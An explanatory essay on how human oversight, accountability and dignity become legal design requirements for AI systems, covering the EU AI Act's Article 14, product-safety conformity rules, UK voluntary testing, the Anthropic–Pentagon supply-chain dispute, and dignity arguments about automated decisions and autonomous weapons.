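# Human Oversight, Accountability and Dignity as Legal Requirements in AI System Design

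## What does it mean to make oversight, accountability or dignity a binding design requirement?

Many codes of AI ethics share the values of human oversight, accountability and human dignity. Some legislatures have now turned these values, in part, into conditions that a company must meet before it may sell an AI system or put one to use. Such a binding design requirement governs how developers build a system and applies before the system has harmed anyone. The most detailed example is the European Union's AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which keeps its strictest design duties, short of outright bans, for "high-risk" systems in fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment.

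### A review screen that a vendor offers, and one that the law requires

The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its guidance on the Act, describes a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool compares CVs, past placements and measures of social and emotional skills with a job description or data on earlier hires, and produces a score for each applicant, a "top 5" list or a label such as "low fit". Recruiters receive the shortlist and can review, override or add to it. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of applicants of one gender or applicants with disabilities.

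The company behind such a tool might voluntarily add a review screen. The screen might explain each score and let the recruiter reorder the list, or it might have only a button marked "accept all". The company can limit the screen to its most expensive subscription, and can remove it next year if customers complain that it slows them down. Applicants have no say in these decisions and may never learn that the tool exists.

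A binding requirement removes most of those choices. The current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the company to design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The company must do this before the first sale and be able to prove it, and a customer who would prefer a cheaper version without the controls cannot waive the duty. If the controls are a sham, a public authority can order the tool off the market. The law does not prescribe how to achieve effective oversight, so a company may use a review screen or something quite different.

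A recruiter's presence also does not take the tool out of the high-risk category. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement matters to the classification only where it helps to show that the system performs a narrow or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that finds free interview slots is therefore exempt, but software that runs background checks on applicants is not, because it profiles them and profiling rules out the exemption. The Commission gives the human reviewer little weight in the background-check example. Human review is formally part of the process, but in practice the risk scores heavily influence who advances, so the software materially influences the outcome.

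### Who is who

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. Under the legal definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the recruiter's employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own use can be both, because "putting into service" includes supply for own use, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains.

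An affected person is someone about whom an organisation uses an AI system's output. This person is often neither the system's customer nor its user. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group on AI called this person the "subject" and gave the example of someone whose benefits claim an authority grants or rejects with the help of an AI system. A design requirement exists largely for the benefit of this person, who has no contract with the company that must meet it.

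### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

Human oversight is the deliberate work of people an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. People often use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" instead. "Human in the loop" means that an output takes effect only after a person acts on it, while "human on the loop" means that the system acts by itself but a person monitors it and can step in.

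Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by whether the process would still produce a decision without that person. A recruiter is in the loop if no applicant hears anything until the recruiter confirms the list, a position Baum and Laux compare to a gate. The recruiter is on the loop, and works like a switch, if the tool sends out rejections at midnight unless somebody stops it. An older scale of automation puts these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion once the human approves, and at level six, the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux argue that this small step gives the person a different kind of role, because a decision that gets no response is blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six.

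A person on the loop can also act at different times. A recruiter who watches the rankings as they come in can still step in for an individual applicant. A personnel manager who reads through last month's rankings and notices that people with career breaks keep ending up at the bottom is too late to help those people, but can have the tool changed for later applicants. Baum and Laux add a third possibility, which they call anticipatory. Somebody sets limits in advance, for instance that the tool may never reject an applicant who holds the required licence, and revises them based on how the tool behaves. They count this as human involvement, rather than ordinary design, only if the limits stay open to revision during the system's life.

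They therefore argue, contrary to common usage, that oversight in the legal sense is a corrective role and so belongs on the loop. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every list without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing. They add that the overseer must have systematic preparation for the task and a real capacity to intervene.

This is a proposal about how people ought to use the words. Article 14 contains neither phrase, so the statute does not settle the matter. But its warning about automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt) singles out systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. The recruiter uses such a system, so the drafters probably regarded the person who takes the decision as one of the overseers. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they treat the combination as a design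 problem because someone who runs a process is badly placed to keep a critical distance from it. They propose either a second overseer who looks at the overall pattern of decisions, or software that shows the recruiter where his or her judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

Terms for human oversight have other meanings in older documents. The High-Level Expert Group on AI used "human in the loop" to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which it thought "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". "Human on the loop" meant that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. "Human in command" was a wider category, in which people oversee the whole activity of a system, including its social effects, and can decide not to use it at all.

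European law also provides for human intervention and human review, which are easy to confuse with human oversight. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, compares the three. Human intervention comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right, with many exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similar effects. Where an exception applies, people are instead protected by safeguards such as a right to human intervention. Human review comes from the rules for online platforms, which allow software to take down a post but require qualified staff to be involved when the user complains. A job applicant could invoke the GDPR right against an employer today, but that right applies to a decision about one person and doesn't specify how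 the software company should have built the tool.

### An activity, a relation and a limit

Oversight is something people do, whereas accountability is a relation in which an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to someone else, can be judged for it and can face consequences. A recruiter may be accountable to an employer, for example, and the employer to a court. Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. A recruiter may watch the rankings closely but answer to nobody for errors they miss, and a court may hold an employer responsible for rankings that no human looked at.

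Software cannot be a party to such a relation, because it has no legal personality and nobody can sue it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, treat this as one of the main arguments for oversight, since liability for an unfair outcome is easier to allocate if the law places a natural person over the system. They also point out that the AI Act does not itself regulate liability. It distributes obligations between providers and deployers, which only indirectly affects who will be liable. A designer can contribute evidence. A tool that logs which score a recruiter saw and what the recruiter then did makes a later explanation possible, though it does not make anyone give one.

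Human dignity is the equal worth of every person, and in law it forbids treating people as mere objects. It is a reason to require oversight and accountability. If a company rejects a job applicant because of a score that no one examined, the applicant can object to being treated as a thing, even if the score was accurate and a human recruiter might have reached the same result.

The kind of oversight needed also depends on its purpose, and Corrêa and colleagues find several purposes in the literature. If the aim is to catch errors and bias, it is an open question whether a person is the best overseer, and they note that technology is better for some tasks, such as monitoring an electricity grid. If the aim is to keep a responsible human in charge, or to leave room for empathy, a machine cannot substitute for a person. Their example of empathy is a teacher who talks to a failing student,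 learns that the student looks after younger siblings, and extends a deadline; a more accurate grading system would still have failed the student.

Dignity also sets a limit, because some uses of AI remain unacceptable however well they are supervised. The law sets such a limit by banning the use, and a provider cannot make a banned system lawful by adding a stop button. A recent addition to the Act's list bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

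Oversight, accountability and dignity therefore differ in how far they can be written into a specification. Engineers can build a pause function for oversight and test whether it works. They can also build the records that accountability relies on, but the accountability relationship itself has to come from institutions outside the product. Dignity has no component that engineers can build. It can justify a requirement or rule out a product, but whether it can do more as a design rule is disputed.

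### How product-safety law makes a requirement bind

The Act makes its requirements binding by using the method of European product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machines. The European Parliament and Council first set out the general result, which lawyers call an essential requirement. In this case, they required that people be able to oversee the system effectively, but did not specify screens, buttons or response times.

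The detail comes from a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For the ranking tool, a standard might describe how to test whether recruiters can interpret the scores and stop the system. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough.

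The provider then assesses its system against the requirements, assembles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The provider of a hiring tool does all of this itself, but an independent assessment body must take part for some biometric systems. After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, investigate the product, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

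This arrangement lets a short legal text cover products that its drafters never imagined. However, a word like "effectively" has little fixed meaning until somebody writes the standard, and in most cases the company that wants to sell a system is the first to judge whether it complies. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act in 2025, the essential requirement was already law, but the Commission reported delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements.

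### From a checklist to a statute

The content of the duty appeared in non-binding guidelines before it became law. In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body with members from universities, companies and civil society. On 8 April 2019 the group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which listed seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight and ending with accountability.

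They did contain a draft list of questions that an organisation could use to examine its own systems. After a trial in the second half of 2019, which included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final assessment list in July 2020. Its questions include whether the overseers have had specific training, whether there is a way to detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether developers have ensured "a 'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". Organisations could use the parts that suited them and add others. The group did not guarantee that a system that passed would meet even the group's own seven requirements.

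The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turned the stop button from a checklist item into a legal requirement. Article 14 includes it among the things that a high-risk system must make possible, in words close to those of the 2020 checklist. A company that answered no to the checklist learned only that its product lacked a stop button. Once the statutory duty applies, the company may not sell that product as a high-risk system. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, stresses how unusual it was for the EU to choose binding rules, when regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

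The stated purpose of oversight changed between the guidelines and the Act. The guidelines tied oversight to human autonomy and dignity, and the Act's preamble repeats that language. Article 14's operative text, however, gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Corrêa and colleagues remark that autonomy is no longer an explicit aim there. Dignity is still covered because it is a fundamental right in EU law, but designers now consider it as one item in a risk assessment. The older language still has some influence through the courts. Schwemer and Koivisto observe in their Verfassungsblog post that human oversight is both a legal norm, in Article 14, and a principle that helps to interpret the rest of the Act.

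The duty does not yet apply to the ranking tool. High-risk rules for hiring software were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, the company can sell its tool without a review screen under the AI Act.

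## Why bind designers instead of leaving these features to their choice?

A company that sells a hiring tool already has some reasons to let people supervise it. A recruiter who can question a strange score makes fewer bad hires, and an employer that loses a discrimination case may look for another vendor. Supporters of binding rules think these reasons are too weak to protect applicants. Opponents reply that a legislature knows less about the software than its developers do and is likely to require the wrong features.

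### What the market leaves out

The employer buys the tool, but many of its mistakes harm applicants, who have no part in the sale. Economists call this kind of effect an externality. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, start from the standard premise that private firms supply too little of what benefits society and too much of what harms it, which gives regulators a reason to step in.

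To take invented figures, suppose a review screen that explains each score and logs what recruiters did adds €10,000 a year to the cost of serving one employer. The employer would pay €6,000 for it, because it prevents some bad hires and some lawsuits. It is worth €9,000 to applicants, who would otherwise lose some jobs to errors. The screen is worth €15,000 in total, but the employer is the only party with a contract and will not pay the full €10,000. The market omits a worthwhile feature whenever v < c < v + b, where v is the feature's value to the employer, b is its value to applicants and c is its cost.

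The same inequality also limits the argument. If applicants gained only €3,000, the screen would cost more than it was worth to everyone combined, and a law requiring it would waste money. The argument therefore supports binding rules mainly for systems whose errors seriously harm outsiders. The EU's AI Act gives roughly this justification for limiting its design duties to high-risk systems. Someone who bases the duty on dignity would require human attention even where it costs more than it saves.

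Competition makes the problem worse. A conscientious vendor could build the screen and charge €10,000 more, but a rival that leaves it out can undercut that vendor, and employers that value the screen at €6,000 will switch. Employers also find it hard to tell a working screen from a decorative one, so even an employer willing to pay the full price may end up with the cheap version. A legal duty makes both vendors bear the cost. The duty is less needed where buyers demand such features themselves, as when a bank insists on detailed logs and rewards the vendor that supplies them.

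Some features also have to be built in early. An employer that buys a ranking tool can train its recruiters and give them more time, but it usually cannot make someone else's software explain a score or record what the recruiter saw. The vendor can add a log in a later update, but that will not recover the history of earlier decisions. Releasing the most capable models may be irreversible. A House of Commons committee heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once people have copied and distributed them widely, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

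A company can also withdraw a voluntary safeguard. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump. It allowed for later regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A signatory that stops using the auditors breaks its promise but not the law. Statutes can change too, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules shows, but a parliament has to change them in public and for every company at once.

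### The case for leaving the choice to companies

The main objection to a mandate is that it prescribes a particular method. If a law requires an explanation beside every score, vendors will supply explanations, even if recruiters judge better when they write down their own opinion before seeing the score. Coglianese and Lazer list several advantages of letting firms devise their own controls: the people who know most about the risks and possible controls usually work for the company, managers are more likely to follow rules they regard as their own, and firms with some latitude can experiment and find better solutions.

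A legislature can leave designers much of their choice by requiring a result and leaving the method open, as Article 14 of the AI Act mostly does. But Article 14 still requires the overseer to be a human being. Even if a vendor's auditing software caught more unfair rankings than any recruiter could, the vendor would have to build its ranking tool so that a person can oversee it. That looks like a mistake if oversight exists only to catch errors, but not if it also keeps a responsible person in charge. The vendor can also run the auditing software alongside human oversight. Some critics argue that a mandated overseer gives false assurance, but that depends on how well people catch a machine's errors in practice.

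Compliance also has fixed costs. If testing and documentation cost a vendor €200,000 (again an invented figure), that comes to €100 per customer for a firm with 2,000 customers and €10,000 for a firm with 20. The rule could protect large vendors from the newcomers most likely to offer something better. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the British firm Brabners, reports a wider worry in the technology sector that excessive regulation would stifle innovation, partly because developers keep changing AI products after release. The lawyers also doubt that a single regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

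Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms with simpler paperwork, subsidised testing or longer deadlines. Exempting them from the duty itself is harder to justify, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses the job whether the tool came from a start-up or a large company.

### Three forms a rule can take

The strength of these objections depends on the form of the rule. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. A management-based rule governs how the firm plans, a technology-based rule prescribes what it does or builds, and a performance-based rule sets the result it must reach.

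A rule that prescribes the hiring tool's design might require a panel of reasons beside every score and ban any "accept all" button. An inspector could check compliance in minutes by opening the software. But a recruiter can ignore the panel, and a vendor with a better idea still has to build it.

Under a performance rule, a testing body might insert mistakes into a sample of rankings and require that trained recruiters using the tool catch, say, 80% of them. The vendor could reach that figure by showing reasons for each ranking, adding a second reader or using a different kind of score. But performance is hard to measure. Recruiters who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual, and nobody can easily find out which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

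Under a management rule, the company must identify hazards, choose controls, monitor them, correct failures and keep records. One of Coglianese and Lazer's main examples is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse every stage of processing, find the points where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point and decide in advance what to do if a reading exceeded it. A plant does not need approval for its plan, but the department can inspect the plan and the records, take its own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or if contaminated food leaves the building.

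An inspector will not see bias in a hiring tool's ranking by looking at the screen. A vendor under this kind of rule might decide that the greatest risk arises when the tool cuts 400 applicants to a shortlist of five. It could set a limit on how far shortlisting rates may differ between men and women, and commit to suspending the tool when a month's results exceed that limit.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management rules can work well where firms differ a lot and regulators have trouble monitoring results. Both conditions seem to hold for AI. But "good management" is ambiguous, so a company can write an impressive plan and change very little. Coglianese and Lazer also set aside whether the benefits exceed the costs, so a management rule could work and still do less good than its costs justify.

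Oversight duties mix all three forms. In the AI Act, the stop function is a prescribed feature, although a provider may use a similar procedure instead of a button. The requirement that people can oversee the system effectively is a performance rule without a numerical threshold. The duty to run and document a risk-management process is a management rule. The complaint that mandates freeze designs therefore applies mostly to the stop function and to whatever details the technical standards add. A better complaint about the effective-oversight requirement is that a company can't be sure in advance whether it has complied.

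### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

Britain has left much more to developers. Its government-run AI Security Institute tests and studies advanced models, but only with the developers' cooperation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining whether this arrangement and existing law protect people. It held ten oral evidence sessions and received over 70 written submissions before publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026.

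The committee concluded that the law applies mainly at the point of deployment, which leaves responsibility with the users of AI rather than its designers. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block one that poses unacceptable risks. The AI Security Institute has no statutory power either.

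A British employer can face a claim over a discriminatory shortlist even if the vendor chose the training data and designed the screen. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. It also found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. These findings weaken the argument that employers will pass the pressure of ordinary liability back to vendors and so give them enough reason to build in oversight. Vendors may use contracts to avoid liability, and applicants may never know they have a claim.

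The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill that would require prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights and impose due diligence duties on designers, developers and deployers. These duties are management rules in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing, according to a summary published by Mondaq. The committee also tried to avoid prescribing how to meet the requirements. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, explains that the committee prefers broad principles in the statute, with the detail in codes of practice that are quicker to update.

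Anyone can check the law to confirm that the powers are lacking, but whether a new statute would do better is a matter of judgment. Not every witness thought one was necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq reports. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has defended "robust regulation at the point of use" in a parliamentary exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief.

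The Commons committee that heard about models that cannot be recalled also looked at voluntary testing. Developers assured it that they would not release unsafe models. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the evidence showed that companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them, while independent evaluators had no guaranteed access. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development as well as after deployment.

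In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, and it later planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Its reply to the human rights committee, which missed the deadline of 14 November 2026, commits it to neither step, nor to a new regulator. The government says only that it will keep the framework under review, as the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, though they can decline it.

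### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

In the United States, a company's refusal to give up its own limits led to a dispute over military use of its AI. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company on classified government networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to government. That September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

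The Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, but it turned to a rarely used supply-chain statute, as the Yale Journal on Regulation notes. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth also designated the company under a second statute. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

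The government argues that a supplier that trains a model to refuse some tasks might also make it refuse national-security work that the Pentagon considers authorised under the contract. Anthropic answers that Congress aimed the statute at hostile foreign actors, that Hegseth bypassed the statute's protections for notice and a chance to respond, and that the designation was retaliation for the company's speech about AI safety.

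Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because the two statutes differ. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, and on 27 August the court set aside the designation at issue there. The statute in that case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court held that this did not describe a company enforcing contractual limits in good faith. It also found a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

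On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought motive irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that this reading would presumptively cover every government contractor. On 18 November the administration urged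 the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Anthropic kept its last two limits despite serious consequences, so a company can hold to a voluntary limit even when doing so hurts it. But by its own account, Anthropic had given up its other limits at the insistence of one customer, and that customer can look for a supplier with no such limits. A law binding every supplier would have removed that option. The appeals court's ruling also makes voluntary limits riskier, because a safety restriction trained into a model can now count as a supply-chain risk when the buyer is the Pentagon.

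The Pentagon has a fair point about legitimacy, since nobody elected Anthropic and it is odd for a private company to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. That is a reason for legislators to set the limits, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation of all US frontier AI companies. In this case, though, the limits would have to come from the same state that wanted them removed. Even the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

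## What does human dignity demand of an AI system, and can it be written as a design rule?

People who base human oversight on dignity would keep a recruiter supervising hiring software even when the software makes fewer mistakes than the recruiter. Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of reasoning, most famously in a German case about hijacked aircraft.

### The passengers on the hijacked plane

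The legal idea of dignity owes much to Immanuel Kant, who distinguished things that have a price, which an equivalent can replace, from beings that have a dignity. Kant thought a person has no equivalent because people can choose their own ends and govern themselves by reason, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means. This still allows an employer to use a warehouse worker as a means of shipping parcels, if the worker has agreed to the job and can object or leave.

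Under Article 1 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, human dignity is inviolable and all state authority must respect and protect it. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses almost the same words. A state may limit most rights if it has a good enough reason and the limit is proportionate, but German constitutional law does not let the state limit dignity this way. Both articles mainly bind public authorities, so a private company that sells a hiring tool usually has to deal with dignity only once a legislature has turned it into a more specific rule.

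The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* shows how the principle works. A German statute allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. Suppose the plane carries 100 passengers and is heading for a stadium with 5,000 people in it (the figures are invented). If only the number of lives counts, the minister should give the order.

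The court held that the legislature may not authorise this, because a state that kills the passengers and crew to save others treats them as objects, just as the hijackers do. They have no influence over what is happening to them. The court called the idea that passengers consent to the risk by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that they are doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it is left, and people on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening on board. The state has a duty to protect the people in the stadium, but only by constitutional means.

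The court took a different view of a plane carrying only the attackers. They chose to attack and can save themselves by turning away, so holding them responsible treats them as people who make choices. The court still struck down the whole provision, because the federal parliament had no power to enact it. The court did not decide how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway.

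The judgment supports one part of the dignity argument about AI, that better overall results do not always justify what a decision does to an individual. It gives less support to the idea that a human must decide. Under the statute, the minister or a deputy would have considered each case in person, and the court still struck it down. The court was concerned with what the state would do to the passengers, who could do nothing to prevent it. Rejecting a job application is also very different from firing a missile, and the court said that whether a measure turns someone into an object depends on the specific situation.

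### Being heard, getting reasons and being understood

Some laws nevertheless require a human decision-maker. Data-protection law in the EU restricts solely automated decisions, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that an algorithmic risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq looked for a general justification for such rules and found none. The paper concentrates on government decisions, but most of its arguments also apply to employers.

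One argument is that the affected person should be heard. Huq describes how the authorities denied Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed someone she could tell what she knew about her case and the software did not take into account.

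Huq answers that a rule has to work for everyone, and reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. If software gets 50 out of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 20 of those mistakes but overturn 30 correct decisions, 60 people end up with the wrong result. Appeals may also come from people whose decisions were correct. In a later essay for the magazine Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq gives the example of a grading system whose low marks are correct. If mainly wealthy parents object, and fallible reviewers give way to them, the error rate rises.

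This is a good reply to people who want human review to make decisions more accurate, but not to people who want a hearing for its own sake. Huq doubts that the law gives much weight to that wish, and points out that most American criminal defendants exercise their right to counsel by having a lawyer speak for them. The example seems weak because the lawyer still speaks to a human judge or jury.

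This part of the debate has changed since 2020, when scoring tools worked from a fixed set of data about each person. With a current language model, an applicant can explain a career break, answer a question about it and have the score revised. In a practical sense the applicant has had a hearing, and anyone who still objects must explain why it matters that no other person took part.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) offer a partial explanation. They argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes what is being decided. An employer that once asked whether somebody would be a good colleague may end up asking how closely a CV resembles earlier ones. But they also accept that people often review an algorithm's output badly. Their argument therefore supports giving the decision to a person from the start more than it supports adding a reviewer at the end.

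The affected person might also want reasons. Huq points out that human institutions are often opaque too. A defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm, and the clearest account of a program's prediction may come from another program. That is true of explanations, but a person who asks for reasons often wants a justification. An applicant who learns that a fourteen-month gap in employment lowered the score may still ask why a gap should count against anyone. Somebody has to defend that choice. An employer could defend its criteria publicly and in advance, rather than leaving this to the person who handles the file.

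The hardest argument to test is that only someone who understands what is at stake should make a grave decision. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, imagines a computer whose rulings lawyers cannot tell apart from a human judge's. He thinks we would still not accept that a computer can dispense justice. He compares a computer's decisions to a mandatory death penalty, where legislators, before knowing the facts of any particular case, fix the sentence for everyone who meets certain criteria.

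Huq thinks dignity may instead favor a machine decision-maker. A welfare applicant who has to describe personal failures to a hurried official may feel humiliated, and the official may dislike the applicant. Some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Both views of dignity are plausible, and which one fits probably depends on the person. This supports letting affected people choose a human decision-maker, where the burden is bearable, more than it supports imposing one on all of them.

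### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq would limit what machines decide, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. In Huq's view, machines should not make ethical judgments, which excludes much of what courts do, or be used where no measurable quantity stands for what the decision-maker wants to know. If nothing measurable tracks job performance, for example, an employer should stop using software to evaluate it. That test could rule out a hiring tool that labels people "low fit", however carefully a recruiter reviews the label. Machines could still make decisions that an organisation makes in large numbers and for which it has enough good historical data.

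For those decisions, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. The tool would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a Regulatory Review essay on Huq's article, summarizes the underlying idea as the view that people should have a claim to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

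Requirements for data quality and error rates would be much easier to write into a specification than dignity. A testing body can check the data and measure error rates for different groups, and an authority can order the vendor to fix a tool that fails. Insisting on human judgment can also make results worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Human choices replaced it, and the city found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The change could do little for human dignity, because the tool assessed pipes rather than people.

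But a low error rate doesn't help the 2% of people whose cases are decided wrongly. In the hijacking judgment, the court rejected the idea that a benefit to many people determines what the state may do to an individual, at least when the state is deliberately killing innocent people. For a parking permit, a well-tested tool and a quick way to correct mistakes are probably enough. The case for a human decision becomes stronger as the harm becomes more serious and harder to undo, and it is strongest for killing.

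### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous warfare was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and many people who want to ban such weapons say the weapons violate human dignity. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) names Heyns, the philosopher Peter Asaro and Human Rights Watch among them.

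Heyns separates whether autonomous weapons can follow the laws of war from whether anyone should use them if they can. On the first question, he accepts that machines may sometimes do better than soldiers, because a robot feels no fear or anger and can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. He expects such cases to become more common.

Heyns's objection on the second question applies even to lawful targets. He argues that an algorithm reduces the target to an object to be destroyed, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. When soldiers fight, an attack must be lawful, and a human being must also think it warranted in that particular case. Autonomous weapons, he argues, remove the second requirement. To show what could be lost, he cites Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who in December 1943 escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. Heyns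 also thinks that citizens lose something when a state uses these weapons in their name, because nobody on their side exercises moral judgment.

Mercy is an awkward foundation for a right, however, because nobody is entitled to it, as Huq remarks in the context of courts. A soldier who is free to spare an enemy may also act out of revenge instead. And Heyns admits that many targets in modern warfare have no real chance to appeal to anybody. A person targeted by a cruise missile, for example, cannot appeal to the officer who launches it.

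*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's view. Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, including rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be treated merely as a means. He does not think that an attack demeans its victims simply because a machine chose them. He accepts that living under the threat of unpredictable weapons could cause civilians such intense dread that it violates their dignity, much as torture does, but piloted drones can cause the same dread. Sharkey favours a ban on autonomous weapons but concludes that they are not unique in compromising dignity and that campaigners should not rely on the dignity argument alone.

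Koch also notes in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and without medical care. If a more precise autonomous weapon killed at once, dignity might even count in its favour.

Campaigners keep using the dignity argument because, as the article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* points out in urging them to put dignity first, it is less open to technological fixes. Better targeting would remove the justification for a ban based on poor targeting, but not for one based on dignity. But better test results can never prove the dignity argument wrong either, so a great deal depends on whether its moral premise is right.

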